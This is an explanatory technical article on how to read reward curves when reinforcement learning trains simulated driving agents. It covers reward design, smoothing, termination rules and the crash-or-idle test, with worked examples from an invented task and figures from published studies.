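# Reading reward curves when driving agents are trained by reinforcement learning

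## How a driving agent's reward curve is produced

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. In automated driving, the agent steers and accelerates a vehicle, nearly always in a simulator, and the reward combines several things that the developers care about, such as distance covered, collisions and comfort. A reward curve plots the average total reward per drive against the amount of training. Developers watch it during training, which often takes days, to see whether the agent is improving.

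Producing a reward curve involves adding, averaging, smoothing and sometimes rescaling the rewards the agent receives in simulation. Each operation affects the curve's height or shape, so the same driving can produce quite different curves.

### The training loop

A driving simulator advances in short steps, often of a tenth of a second. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings. In *V-Max*, an open framework for training driving agents (Charraut, Tournaire et al., 2025), the observation includes the eight nearest objects, the five nearest traffic lights, the road boundaries and ten points along the intended route, five metres apart. The agent responds with an action, which in *V-Max* is an acceleration and a steering command. The simulator then moves the vehicle accordingly and computes the reward for that step.

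The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, in practice a neural network. An episode is one drive from the start until the vehicle finishes, crashes or reaches the time limit. The return, or total reward, is the sum of all rewards in an episode. A termination rule sets which events end the episode. In V-Max, these are a collision, leaving the road and crossing an intersection on red. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which covers about 100 papers that use the CARLA driving simulator, also lists reaching the goal, running out of time and standing still for too long. The termination rule affects the curve because a vehicle collects no more rewards or penalties once its episode ends.

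The learning algorithm periodically changes the network's parameters based on the rewards, a step called a policy update. An update can draw on a large amount of driving. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026), a simulator that renders each agent's camera view, runs 20,480 road users at once under one shared policy. Each round of learning uses 128 steps from each road user, for a total of 2,621,440 steps, or about 73 hours of simulated time. The algorithm goes through this data twice, in batches of up to 65,536 steps, and then collects new driving with the changed policy. A run of 50 billion steps contains about 19,000 such rounds. During training, developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, which they can test later or return to.

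Most of the studies in the following sections use one of two learning algorithms, and the review by Delavari and colleagues describes both.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) collects driving data with the current policy and compares the outcome of each action with the prediction of a second network, the critic. The difference is the action's advantage. In its simplest form, this is the reward just received plus the critic's estimate of future reward from the next moment, minus its estimate from the current moment. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than 10 or 20 per cent in one round.

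Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past steps in a buffer and learns from random samples of them, so one reward can be used in many updates, long after the drive is over. Two critics estimate how much reward will follow an action. SAC uses the lower estimate to counter over-optimism and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. It also adds a bonus for randomness in the policy to keep the agent exploring, but this bonus is part of the learning objective and is not included in the reward that the simulator computes.

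### What a driving reward contains

A driving reward is usually a sum of terms, each multiplied by a weight. The table shows an example, the reward used on a map of Tartu, Estonia, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). The agents in that paper learn by self-play, which means that the other moving vehicles run the same policy. In the table, *w* is the weight and *v* is the vehicle's speed in metres per second.

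| Reward term | When it applies | Amount | Range of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | On coming within 1 to 3 m of a waypoint | +0.25 | Fixed |
| Vehicle collision | On hitting another vehicle | −*w*(1 + 0.1*v*) | 0 to 1 |
| Road border | On hitting the border | −*w*(1 + 0.1*v*) | 0 to 1 |
| Red light | On crossing the stop line during red | −*w* | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | Each step with acceleration above 3 m/s², lengthwise or sideways | −*w* | 0 to 0.01 |
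| Lane centre | Each step with the heading within 60° of the road's direction | *w* times a score that falls with distance from the centre, or from a point up to 0.3 m beside it | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Alignment | Each step | *w* times a score that falls as the heading departs from the road's direction | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Movement | Each step at 2.5 m/s or faster | 0.00025 times the cosine of the angle to the road, never below zero | Fixed |

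The reward terms differ widely in size. With a weight of 1, a collision at 10 m/s subtracts 2.0, which is as much as a vehicle can gain from all of its waypoints, of which it has at most eight. The movement term adds 0.1 over a full 40-second episode. The lane-centre and alignment terms are shaping terms, which guide how the agent drives but do not measure an outcome of the drive.

The simulator draws most of the weights at random for each vehicle and gives them to the policy as inputs. When a vehicle hits another vehicle, its drive ends only if its own randomly drawn collision weight is at least 0.5, and the same threshold applies to hitting the road border. One vehicle can therefore lose 1.9 in reward and stop, while another has the same crash at the same speed, loses 0.1 and drives on.

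Other developers fix the weights in advance. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares two policies with the same network architecture, both trained with PPO but on different rewards. The simple reward covers only goals, collisions and leaving the road, with a weight of 0.5 on each of the two penalties. The complex reward raises both weights to 3.0 and adds small terms for comfort, lane position, speed and reversing. The two policies' returns would be on different scales even if the vehicles drove identically.

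Delavari and colleagues find that collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the lane centre are among the most frequent reward terms in the CARLA literature. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sort driving terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the papers they review add the terms up, and many leave out comfort. An agent trained without a comfort term has no per-term curve for comfort (a reward curve for that term alone), even if it drives roughly.

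### An invented task for the worked numbers

Published rewards have too many parts for mental arithmetic. The worked numbers from here on come from a task invented for this purpose, which no study has used. A vehicle has to drive a route of 500 metres. One step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the episode ends when the vehicle completes the route, when it collides or after 1,000 steps. The reward has four terms:

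- +0.1 for each metre of progress along the route
- −0.01 for each step
- −0.02 for each step with acceleration above 3 m/s²
- −20 for a collision

Sums are undiscounted, so a point counts the same at the end of the drive as at the beginning.

The proportions are plausible. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of 25 for success and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, along with small rewards for speed and progress. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise rewards distance along the lane and applies a penalty when a crash ends the episode. Having only four terms also fits the advice in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which warns that too many terms make tuning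 harder and can give the learner conflicting signals.

A vehicle travelling at a constant 10 m/s covers one metre per step. It receives 0.1 for the metre and loses 0.01 for the step, so its net reward is 0.09 per step. The route takes 500 steps, so the return is 45.

### From the simulator to the plot

The first step is to sum the rewards over an episode. The clean drive totals 45. A vehicle that drives the same way but hits something at 200 metres collects 200 × 0.09 = 18, loses 20 for the collision and ends at −2. If the software stores each term's sum separately, the developer can plot a curve for each term as well as the total. For the clean drive, the separate sums are +50 for progress and −5 for time.

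The next step is to average the returns over vehicles. Suppose four vehicles start together. Three drive cleanly and receive a return of 45 each, and one crashes at 200 metres and receives −2. Their average return is (3 × 45 − 2) / 4 = 33.25, which none of the four vehicles received. Real runs average over many more vehicles. Sisask and colleagues run 4,096 or 16,384 simulated environments in parallel, depending on the network.

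An episode has no return until it ends, so each point on the curve depends on which episodes have just finished. Suppose the software logs a point after every 128 steps, the length of one round in Pictura, and averages the episodes that finished in that round. If the crashed vehicle finishes in the second round and the clean drives finish in the fourth, the first point on the plot is −2 and the returns of 45 appear two rounds later, even though all four vehicles started at the same time. A full episode in Pictura lasts 1,280 steps, or ten rounds, so the policy is updated several times during the drive and the return can't be attributed to a single checkpoint.

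The resulting curve is jagged, and plotting software commonly smooths it. A common method is the exponential moving average, which replaces each point with a mixture of, for instance, 90 per cent of the previous smoothed value and 10 per cent of the new average return. If the average return falls from a steady 40 to 20 for a single point, the smoothed line dips only to 38. Smoothing also delays the line's response to lasting changes. If the average return jumps from 10 to 40 and stays there, the smoothed line has reached only about 29.5 ten points later. A reader who doesn't know the smoothing setting cannot tell a sudden change from a gradual one, and a brief collapse may hardly show.

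The horizontal axis of a reward curve can count simulator steps, episodes, policy updates or hours. Steps measure how much driving the agent has experienced, while hours measure how long training took, and agents can rank differently depending on which is used. Sisask and colleagues trained two kinds of network for 8 to 10 days each on the same hardware. The lighter one went through 630 years' worth of driving in that time and the other went through 57, so a comparison at equal time gives the lighter network eleven times the experience. PPO trains much faster than SAC in Charraut and colleagues' framework, so they ran PPO for more steps and compared the two algorithms at similar training durations.

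Yin and colleagues show that the choice of horizontal axis can change how two reward curves compare. They trained the same agent twice, with two different programs for drawing the camera images. After the same number of steps, the two versions drove equally well. But one took 3.0 hours to reach two billion steps and the other took 10.2, so the first leads throughout when the curves are plotted against wall-clock time.

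Plotting reward against episodes also distorts the curve, because episode length changes as driving improves. In the invented task, a million steps contain 5,000 drives that crash after 200 steps, or 2,000 clean drives of 500 steps each. An axis in episodes therefore stretches the early, crash-prone part of training and compresses the later part.

### The learner's reward and the logged reward

Some training code alters the reward before the learning algorithm sees it, and a curve of the altered rewards means something different from a curve of the raw ones. Clipping, for example, limits each step's reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to +1, so that one rare event cannot cause a very large update. In the invented task, ordinary steps are worth 0.09 and are unchanged. The step with the collision changes from −19.91 to −1, so the drive that ends in a crash at 200 metres returns +16.9 instead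 of −2. The agent also learns from the clipped reward, in which the crash penalty cancels the reward for about ten metres of progress instead of the two hundred the designers intended.

Normalisation divides the reward by a running estimate of how widely returns vary. If that estimate is 15, a clean drive with a raw reward of 45 appears as 3. If the estimate later falls to 5 because the vehicles have become more consistent, the same drive appears as 9, so the curve can rise even if the driving is no better. Developers who clip or normalise rewards need to log the raw reward first. Yin and colleagues instead normalise the advantages inside PPO, which doesn't change the logged reward.

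Even without such changes, the quantity the algorithm maximises is rarely the plotted return. Most algorithms discount rewards, multiplying each one by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay. With the factor of 0.999 that Yin and colleagues use, the clean drive has a discounted return of 35.4 at its start, compared with 45 undiscounted. Sisask and colleagues, whose episodes stop after 20, 30 or 40 seconds, also add the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed if the drive had continued. A plain sum of the rewards received doesn't include this estimate.

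### Training episodes and evaluation episodes

During training the agent has to try out different actions. PPO and SAC policies give probabilities for actions, and the simulator carries out one drawn at random from them, which is occasionally a poor one. To measure how well the policy drives, a developer can run separate evaluation episodes with learning switched off and the vehicle always taking the most probable action. Training and evaluation returns can differ considerably. Suppose a policy in the invented task always drives cleanly on its most probable actions, but random draws make it crash at 200 metres on one drive in ten. The evaluation return is 45, and the training return is 0.9 × 45 − 0.1 × 2 = 40.3. Both are correct, and readers can't tell which one a line shows if the plot label reads only "reward".

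The conditions also often differ between training and evaluation. Charraut and colleagues train on one part of a collection of recorded traffic scenes and evaluate on another. They repeat each experiment with three seeds, which are numbers that fix a run's random choices. Yin and colleagues evaluate on new scenarios generated on their training maps, each with 60, 120 or 150 road users. Both groups mainly report driving measures, such as the collision rate, which are recorded separately from the reward.

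The Tartu study uses different rewards in training and evaluation. In training, the weights vary from vehicle to vehicle, while evaluation sets every weight to its maximum and the lane-centre offset to zero. The penalty for a collision at 10 m/s averages 1.0 in training and is 2.0 in evaluation, so a policy's training and evaluation returns would differ even if every vehicle drove identically in both.

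## What the sign and level of the total reward mean

The sign of a return does not show whether a vehicle drove well, because it also depends on which terms the designers included in the reward, how large they made them and how long an episode can last. If the designers of the invented task dropped the time penalty, every return would rise even though the vehicles drove exactly as before. A developer can interpret the level of a curve only by comparing it with the returns of drives whose behaviour they already know.

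### Reference drives

Three such reference drives are easy to work out for the invented task:

- **Idling.** The vehicle stays parked until the time limit and loses 0.01 on each of 1,000 steps, for a return of −10.
- **Crashing halfway.** The vehicle drives 250 metres at 10 m/s and hits something. It collects 250 × 0.09 = 22.5 and loses 20, for a return of +2.5.
- **A clean drive.** The return is +45.

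A curve at +2.5 can therefore belong to a policy that crashes on every drive. At 10 m/s, a vehicle that crashes after more than about 222 metres still gets a positive return. A curve that climbs from −20 to −10 and stays there can mean that vehicles that used to crash at once have learned not to move, even though it looks like modest progress.

Averaging makes the total reward more ambiguous. An average return of 20 could come from a policy that drives cleanly 41 per cent of the time and crashes halfway otherwise, from one that drives cleanly 55 per cent of the time and otherwise idles, or from one that always crashes at 444 metres. A higher average rules out more policies. Progress is worth at most 50 and a collision costs 20, so no drive with a collision can reach 30, and an average above 30 means that some vehicles avoided one. But even an average close to the maximum can include crashes.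 An average of 44.9 is 0.1 below the maximum, a gap too small to see on a plot, but if every failure is a halfway crash, it still allows one crash in 425 drives, or one every 212 kilometres.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, estimated the same three returns for rewards from published papers. They assumed good driving up to the crash and left out discounting. Six of their examples show how little the sign has to do with the outcome:

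| Driving task | Idling | Crash halfway | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −120 | about −2,342 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | +0.8 |
| Roundabout in CARLA | −50 | +601.5 | +1,225 |
| The CARLA simulator's original reward | 0 | +501 | +1,003 |
| Following a planned path in CARLA | +25 | +599 | +1,200 |
| Car-racing game | 0 | +532,980 | +1,065,960 |

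The LeTS-Drive reward consists only of penalties, so even a perfect policy would have a negative curve. In the roundabout task, a vehicle that crashes halfway scores more than 600. (For the LeTS-Drive crash, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which is the value for a collision at zero speed. The table uses the average speed that they say they assumed, about 1.35 m/s, and only this value reproduces the rest of their calculation.)

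To work out these returns, a reader needs the full reward, the termination rule, the time limit and the step length. Papers often omit some of these. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and step length, and the team had to request the missing details for the other nine.

### Constant shifts and episode length

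Adding a constant to the reward at every step adds that constant times the number of steps to the return. If all episodes have the same length, every return shifts by the same amount and their order stays the same. Driving episodes rarely have the same length, because a crash or an arrival ends them early, so the constant can change which behaviour has the highest return.

The table compares the original invented task with two variants. One raises the step penalty from 0.01 to 0.05, and the other adds 0.11 to the original reward at every step.

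| Drive | Steps | Original | Step penalty of 0.05 | 0.11 added per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate crash | 1 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Idling | 1,000 | −10 | −50 | +100 |
| Crash halfway | 250 | +2.5 | −7.5 | +30 |
| Clean drive at 10 m/s | 500 | +45 | +25 | +100 |
| Clean drive at 5 m/s | 1,000 | +40 | 0 | +150 |

With the higher step penalty, an immediate crash scores 30 points more than idling, because the crash stops the penalties. Crashing scores higher than idling whenever the step penalty exceeds about 0.02. A clean drive is still the best option at +25, so a fully trained agent would have no reason to crash on purpose. But an agent early in training can't yet complete the route. Crashing quickly is among the highest-scoring things it can do, so it may learn that first.

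The added 0.11 has the opposite effect. A parked vehicle now receives a positive reward at every step, and its total reward equals that of a clean drive at 10 m/s. Driving at 5 m/s earns more than either. If the curve settles at 100, a developer can't tell from that level whether the vehicles are reaching their destination or staying parked.

The sign that matters is that of the reward per step. When a typical step has a negative reward, the agent gains by ending the episode early, and when it has a positive reward, the agent gains by making the episode last. This effect disappears in a task without an end. In one paper covered by the survey by Knox and colleagues, the agent receives +1 at every step of a highway task that has no time limit or termination rule, and this constant does not affect which behaviour ranks highest.

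The return of an idle vehicle can also be misleading, because the plot and the learning algorithm may treat the time limit differently. Under the reward function in LeTS-Drive, a vehicle that idles for 120 seconds loses 120 points. But the training code excludes episodes that reach the time limit from the updates to the value estimate, so the agent's estimates never reflect that loss.

### What happens after a collision

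A collision ends the episode in the invented task. Other simulators halt the vehicle where it is, or let it drive on. With the same weights and the same collision at 250 metres, the return depends heavily on this choice:

- If the episode ends, the return is +2.5.
- If the simulator halts the vehicle until the time limit, the time penalty continues for another 750 steps and the return is −5.
- If the vehicle drives on to its destination, the return is +25, less another 20 for each further collision.

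When a crash ends the episode, the vehicle loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards, in addition to the penalty. In the invented task, the halfway crash lowers the total by 20 through the penalty and by 22.5 through lost reward. In CARLA's original reward, almost all of the loss is the 500 points available on the second half of the route, because the damage term subtracts at most 0.00002.

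In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) end the episode after a collision. Sisask and colleagues do the same for vehicles with a high enough collision weight, reasoning that a real drive ends after a crash and earns nothing more. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) set a vehicle's speed to zero after it collides, leaves the road or runs a red light. The episode continues for the other vehicles, lasting up to 20 seconds in total, but the stopped vehicle can no longer earn the bonus for reaching its goal.

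In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), agents receive 1 for reaching the goal and lose 0.75 for each collision and each time they leave the road. Vehicles keep driving after these events, so one drive can include several penalties. A vehicle that reaches the goal with one collision has a total reward of +0.25, and one that reaches it with two collisions has a total of −0.5.

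Their simulator also supports the other two rules, and Cornelisse and colleagues describe how each affects learning. When vehicles drive on after a crash, the agents see a wide range of situations, but many of these are crash aftermaths that are useless for learning. Early on, a vehicle that moves at random is far more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its goal, so nearly all the feedback is negative and the critic's estimates become too low. The algorithm makes actions such as strong acceleration less probable, and the agents can stop moving. Enough randomness in the policy can prevent this, because some vehicles then reach their goals by chance.

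Removing vehicles when they collide avoids the pessimism if there is no explicit collision penalty. A crashed vehicle only misses the goal reward, so early returns are mostly zero instead of negative. However, most vehicles disappear within ten steps early in training, so constant restarts slow the simulator down, and agents may rarely reach the situations that come later in a drive. Stopping vehicles where they crashed is closest to real life, but the remaining vehicles have to learn to steer around them.

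A termination rule can also end an episode when the vehicle stands still. The path-following reward in the table of published examples gives a parked vehicle about 0.25 per step as partial credit for its speed. Knox and colleagues assume that the rule against standing still ends the episode after ten seconds, which gives the return of +25. Without that rule, a vehicle parked for more than four minutes would earn a higher return than one that crashes halfway, and training in that study had no time limit.

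### The crash-or-idle test

Knox and colleagues used the comparison between two reference drives to test the reward function itself. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash, so a sound reward function should give idling the higher return. A developer can calculate both returns from the reward function without training an agent.

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers, including every paper on reinforcement learning for automated driving that they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from venues specialising in driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for close study and could score nine, since a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth. Seven of the nine rewards gave crashing a higher return than idling. The team did not calculate returns for the nine papers they had not picked, but judged from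 their rewards that a similar share would also favour crashing over idling.

The usual reason for failure is that small rewards for speed or distance add up over hundreds of steps, while the collision penalty applies once. One of the seven rewards adds the vehicle's speed in km/h every tenth of a second and subtracts 100 for hitting another vehicle. At 60 km/h, the vehicle makes up for that penalty in less than two steps. The designers may well have thought 100 was a large number, since it is large compared with the reward for a single step.

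One of the seven failing rewards came from a racing game, where nobody would expect real-world caution. The calculations also involve assumptions, such as the 1 km route that Knox and colleagues used where a paper gave no length. But most of the margins are so wide that other reasonable assumptions would not change the result. In CARLA's original reward, for example, the crash scores 501 points more than idling.

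The invented task also fails the test, because the crash earns a total of +2.5 and idling earns −10. It would pass if the collision penalty were above 32.5.

### Indifference points

Passing the test is a low bar, because it only rules out a preference for certain disaster. Knox and colleagues therefore also asked how much risk of a crash a reward tolerates before idling becomes the better choice. Let *G* be the return of a drive and *p* the probability that a drive succeeds instead of crashing halfway. Driving and idling are equally good when

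*G*(idle) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash).

Solving for *p* gives the indifference point:

*p* = (*G*(idle) − *G*(crash)) / (*G*(success) − *G*(crash)).

At this point there are *p*/(1 − *p*) successful drives for each crash, and the crashed drive covers half a route. The distance driven per collision is therefore

(*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) × route length.

With the original penalty of 20, the invented task has no indifference point, because even a certain crash returns more than idling. If the designers raise the penalty to 40, a halfway crash returns 22.5 − 40 = −17.5, and the indifference point is *p* = (−10 + 17.5) / (45 + 17.5) = 0.12. A policy that completes 12 per cent of its drives and crashes halfway through the rest then earns the same average reward as a parked car. It averages one collision every (0.12/0.88 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.32 km.

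Even under the two published rewards that passed the crash-or-idle test, driving can match idling despite frequent collisions. Their indifference points, where driving and idling earn the same total reward, are one collision per 1.02 km for LeTS-Drive and one per 0.11 km for the intersection task. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels per police-reported collision. Under none of the nine rewards does driving have to be that safe to match idling. With the LeTS-Drive reward, the two are equal at about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's collision rate.

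In the invented task, a clean drive returns 55 more than idling, or 110 per kilometre. The collision penalty has to cancel this advantage over the whole distance between collisions, so the formula reduces to a penalty of 110 × *D* + 5, where *D* is the required distance in kilometres. For one collision per 100,000 km, the penalty is about 11 million.

A penalty of that size would make the reward curve nearly unreadable. If each point averages 4,096 drives, a point with no crashes is at 45, and a point with one crash halfway through a drive is at about −2,640. Improvements in the rest of the driving would be too small to see on the same axis.

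It could also stop the agent from learning to drive at all. An agent early in training that crashes on half of its drives averages about +14 with a penalty of 40, which is better than idling. With a penalty of 200 it averages about −66, so it should stay parked. With a penalty of 11 million, parking remains the better choice until the agent crashes on fewer than one drive in 200,000, and it can't get that good without driving. Knox and colleagues raise this objection themselves, saying that the agent would correctly learn that it is not safe enough to drive and would then stop improving. Cornelisse and colleagues describe agents that can freeze under penalties far below a million, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

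Knox and colleagues reply that this is a training difficulty and does not justify misstating the goal. Whether a given penalty keeps the agent parked depends on how well it currently drives, but the reward should describe what people want from a driver at any skill level. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a lighter penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They seem right about how to define the goal, but their training suggestions are untested for penalties in the millions, and they list learning from a reward that passes their checks as future work.

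### The test applied to recent rewards

The same calculation applies to newer reward functions. The figures below assume a vehicle that drives at 10 m/s in the centre of its lane and either finishes the episode or collides once, halfway through, after which it earns no more reward.

| Reward | Idling | Crash halfway | Success | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 0 | −0.75 | +1 | One collision per 0.11 km |
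| Sisask and colleagues, highest weights | +0.11 | −0.90 | +2.21 | One collision per 0.39 km |
| Rowe and colleagues, careful-driver weights | +0.01 | −3.97 | +1.06 | One collision per 0.86 km |

All three pass the crash-or-idle test under these assumptions, which is an improvement on most of the rewards in the 2021 survey. Their indifference points are still below one kilometre.

The results depend on the details of each setup. Cornelisse and colleagues let vehicles drive on after a collision, so the realistic comparison is with a vehicle that collides once and still reaches its goal. Its return is +0.25, which is higher than the return for idling, so the reward fails this version of the test. The reward used by Sisask and colleagues gives a parked vehicle a slightly positive return, since it can be well centred and well aligned without moving. At a collision weight of 0.5, the lowest at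 which a collision ends a training drive, the halfway crash returns +0.10 and idling returns +0.11, so the two are practically equal. Sisask and colleagues vary the weight because they wanted some reckless drivers in the traffic, but the average training return therefore combines vehicles that are penalised heavily for a crash with others that are barely penalised.

Rowe and colleagues include a small time penalty, which they say discourages stalling. But they apply it only when a vehicle is moving or accelerating, so a parked vehicle is not penalized. The penalty's weight is so small that this has a negligible effect on the return, but calculating the return of an idle drive reveals this kind of mistake.

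If the reward used by Li and Okhrin had only its terms for arrival (+25) and for hitting another vehicle (−10), it would pass the test, because a crash halfway would score lower than staying parked. But a moving vehicle also earns reward for speed and progress, and a parked one earns none, so the crash scores higher if the first half of the drive earns more than 10 points from those terms. Li and Okhrin also train the agent with a separate cost, which measures the risk to all road users. The algorithm tries to keep this cost below a limit while it maximises the reward. Neither a test of the reward alone nor a plot of the return shows this safeguard.

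A trained agent can crash far less often than a low indifference point suggests. Cornelisse and colleagues' agents reached 99.81 per cent of their goals in unseen scenarios, with collisions in 0.44 per cent of cases. They crashed about once every 30 minutes, which at 10 m/s is once every 18 km, compared with an indifference point of 0.11 km. A clean drive still earns more reward than one with a collision, so the agent gains by avoiding collisions wherever it can do so without losing much other reward.

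The size of the crash penalty matters when the safer choice takes longer. Suppose a vehicle halfway through the invented task can pull into a gap in traffic now or wait ten seconds for a safer one. Waiting lowers the return by 1 point, and a crash lowers it by 42.5 points compared with finishing cleanly. If taking the first gap adds a 2 per cent risk of a crash, an agent that maximises its return will take it, because that risk lowers the average return by only 0.85 points.

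## Rises, plateaus, dips and noise

A rise, plateau or dip in a reward curve can have several causes, and some apparent patterns are due to chance.

### What a rise establishes

If a curve rises by more than chance would produce, the policy is collecting more of this reward on these roads and in this traffic, but it may be driving less safely. Suppose a policy in the invented task follows slow traffic at 5 m/s, never crashes and earns a return of 40. It then learns to drive at 10 m/s but crashes halfway through one drive in ten. Its average return rises to 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 40.75, while its crash rate rises from zero to 10 per cent.

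The improvement may also be limited to the training conditions. Charraut and colleagues trained agents on nuPlan, a collection of recorded traffic. The agents got through 95.3 per cent of nuPlan's test scenes without colliding, leaving the road or running a red light, compared with 76.8 per cent of scenes from a second collection, recorded by Waymo.

A curve that averages several runs can rise steadily even if no single run does. Suppose five runs each jump from parking (−10) to clean driving (+45), the first after one million steps, the second after two million, and so on. The average climbs by 11 points per million steps. Plotting the runs separately reveals the jumps, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) does for 30 agents learning a maze. The jumps are worth checking, because an agent's behaviour can also change suddenly when it discovers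 an unwanted way to earn reward.

### Why the curve can fall during normal training

If an algorithm had the exact advantage of every action, it could improve the policy in some situations without making it worse in any, so the discounted return would never fall. Practical algorithms estimate advantages from a limited sample of drives and an imperfect critic. They also store the whole policy in one network, so an update that improves merging can change how the vehicle brakes at traffic lights.

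PPO can still make large changes to the policy despite its clipping rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot with PPO and varied the size of the policy network. The small network reached an average return of 2,201, and the large one ended at −1,180. Each update changed the large network's policy about 33.5 times as much as the small one's, measured by KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a larger network may need a different clipping range or learning rate.

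The plotted return can also fall while the algorithm's objective rises. *CuRLA* (Uppuluri, Patel and colleagues, 2025) trains a driving agent in the CARLA simulator with a discount factor of 0.99. At that factor, the 20-point collision penalty in the invented task counts as only 1.6 points when the crash is 250 steps (25 seconds) away. An update that gains some progress now but causes a crash 25 seconds later can therefore raise the objective while lowering the plotted return. SAC's bonus for randomness can have the same effect.

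### Plateaus

A plateau close to the highest attainable return usually means that the agent has solved the task, and plots of the crash rate and the share of completed routes can confirm this. A lower plateau is harder to interpret. In the invented task, a curve that settles at 40 could come from a policy that drives at 10 m/s and crashes halfway through 12 per cent of its drives, or from one that follows slow traffic at 5 m/s and never crashes. A plot of episode length distinguishes them, because the first policy averages about 470 steps per drive and the second takes 1,000.

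The trailing policy can persist for a long time. Suppose a drive with a successful overtake returns 45, and a failed attempt ends in a crash halfway through the drive. Overtaking then scores higher than trailing only if more than 88 per cent of attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time averages 23.75 on those drives, so the algorithm makes overtaking less likely and the agent gets less practice at it. A plot of overtaking attempts would show them becoming rarer before the return levels off.

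Exploration can also fade across all situations, because the policy tends to concentrate its probabilities on fewer actions as training proceeds. Developers track this with the policy's entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly and low when one action dominates. If entropy drops sharply shortly before the return flattens, the agent has probably stopped trying alternatives. If entropy is still high when the return flattens, another cause is more likely, although a heavy penalty on certain actions can still keep the agent from trying them.

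Sometimes a reward curve plateaus because the reward function gives the agent nothing more for driving better. One of the rewards that Charraut and colleagues tested subtracts 1 for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light, and gives nothing for progress, so its maximum return is zero. Agents trained with it avoided all of these failures in 96.7 per cent of the test scenes, so their average return was only about 0.03 below the maximum. But their progress score, which compares the distance covered with that of the recorded human driver, was 79, against 165 for agents that were also rewarded for progress.

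A developer can distinguish the two cases by calculating the return of the behaviour the agent is missing, as for the reference drives. In the invented task, clean driving at 10 m/s returns 45, so an agent at 40 still has something to learn. Under the safety-only reward, faster driving does not increase the return, so more exploration would not help.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists further reasons why learning can fail. The observation may lack information the agent needs, the network may be too small, or the critic may not connect distant outcomes with earlier decisions. A persistent gap between the critic's predictions and the actual returns suggests one of these problems but does not show which.

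### Dips

An unstable update can cause a dip. Developers can check for this by plotting the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. A spike just before the return drops suggests that the update caused the drop. The developer can then resume training from the last good checkpoint with smaller updates to see whether the dip recurs.

A second cause is a curriculum, a training plan that starts with easy conditions and makes them harder. Suppose a policy in the invented task crashes halfway through 10 per cent of its drives in light traffic and 30 per cent in dense traffic. Its average return is 40.75 in light traffic and 32.25 in dense traffic. If the curriculum switches from light traffic to an equal mixture of the two, the curve falls to 36.5 even though the policy has not changed. Testing every checkpoint on the same fixed set of scenes, with a separate line for each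 traffic density, removes this effect.

*CuRLA* applies such a curriculum to driving. Uppuluri and colleagues train the agent for 3,500 episodes on a highway loop, adding traffic and a collision penalty after the first 1,500. They compare it with a baseline that has no curriculum and uses an older reward, and with a third agent that has traffic from the start and gets the collision penalty after 1,500 episodes. Instead of reward, they plot distance and average speed, which keep the same meaning when the reward changes. They do not plot collisions, although the added penalty was meant to reduce them.

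The curriculum agent's distance curve climbed consistently, while the baseline's dropped and then recovered. Uppuluri and colleagues count this in favour of the curriculum, but their heavy smoothing makes the curves difficult to compare. Their smoothing factor is 0.999, so each new value contributes only 0.1 per cent. If every episode is one point, an agent that fell from 1.5 laps to zero for 100 episodes would lower the line by less than 10 per cent. The curriculum agent could therefore have collapsed briefly when the traffic appeared, with the fall barely showing on its curve. The baseline's dip must have lasted a long time to be visible after this smoothing.

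The smoothing also affects the evaluation results. Both agents completed about 1.5 laps in training and 0.3 in evaluation. Uppuluri and colleagues evaluated once every ten episodes, which gives about 350 points. Depending on how the software starts the moving average, the last point on the evaluation curve either gives the first evaluation 70 per cent of the weight or is close to a plain average of all 350. In both cases it includes much early, poor driving, so the trained agents may have averaged more than 0.3 laps.

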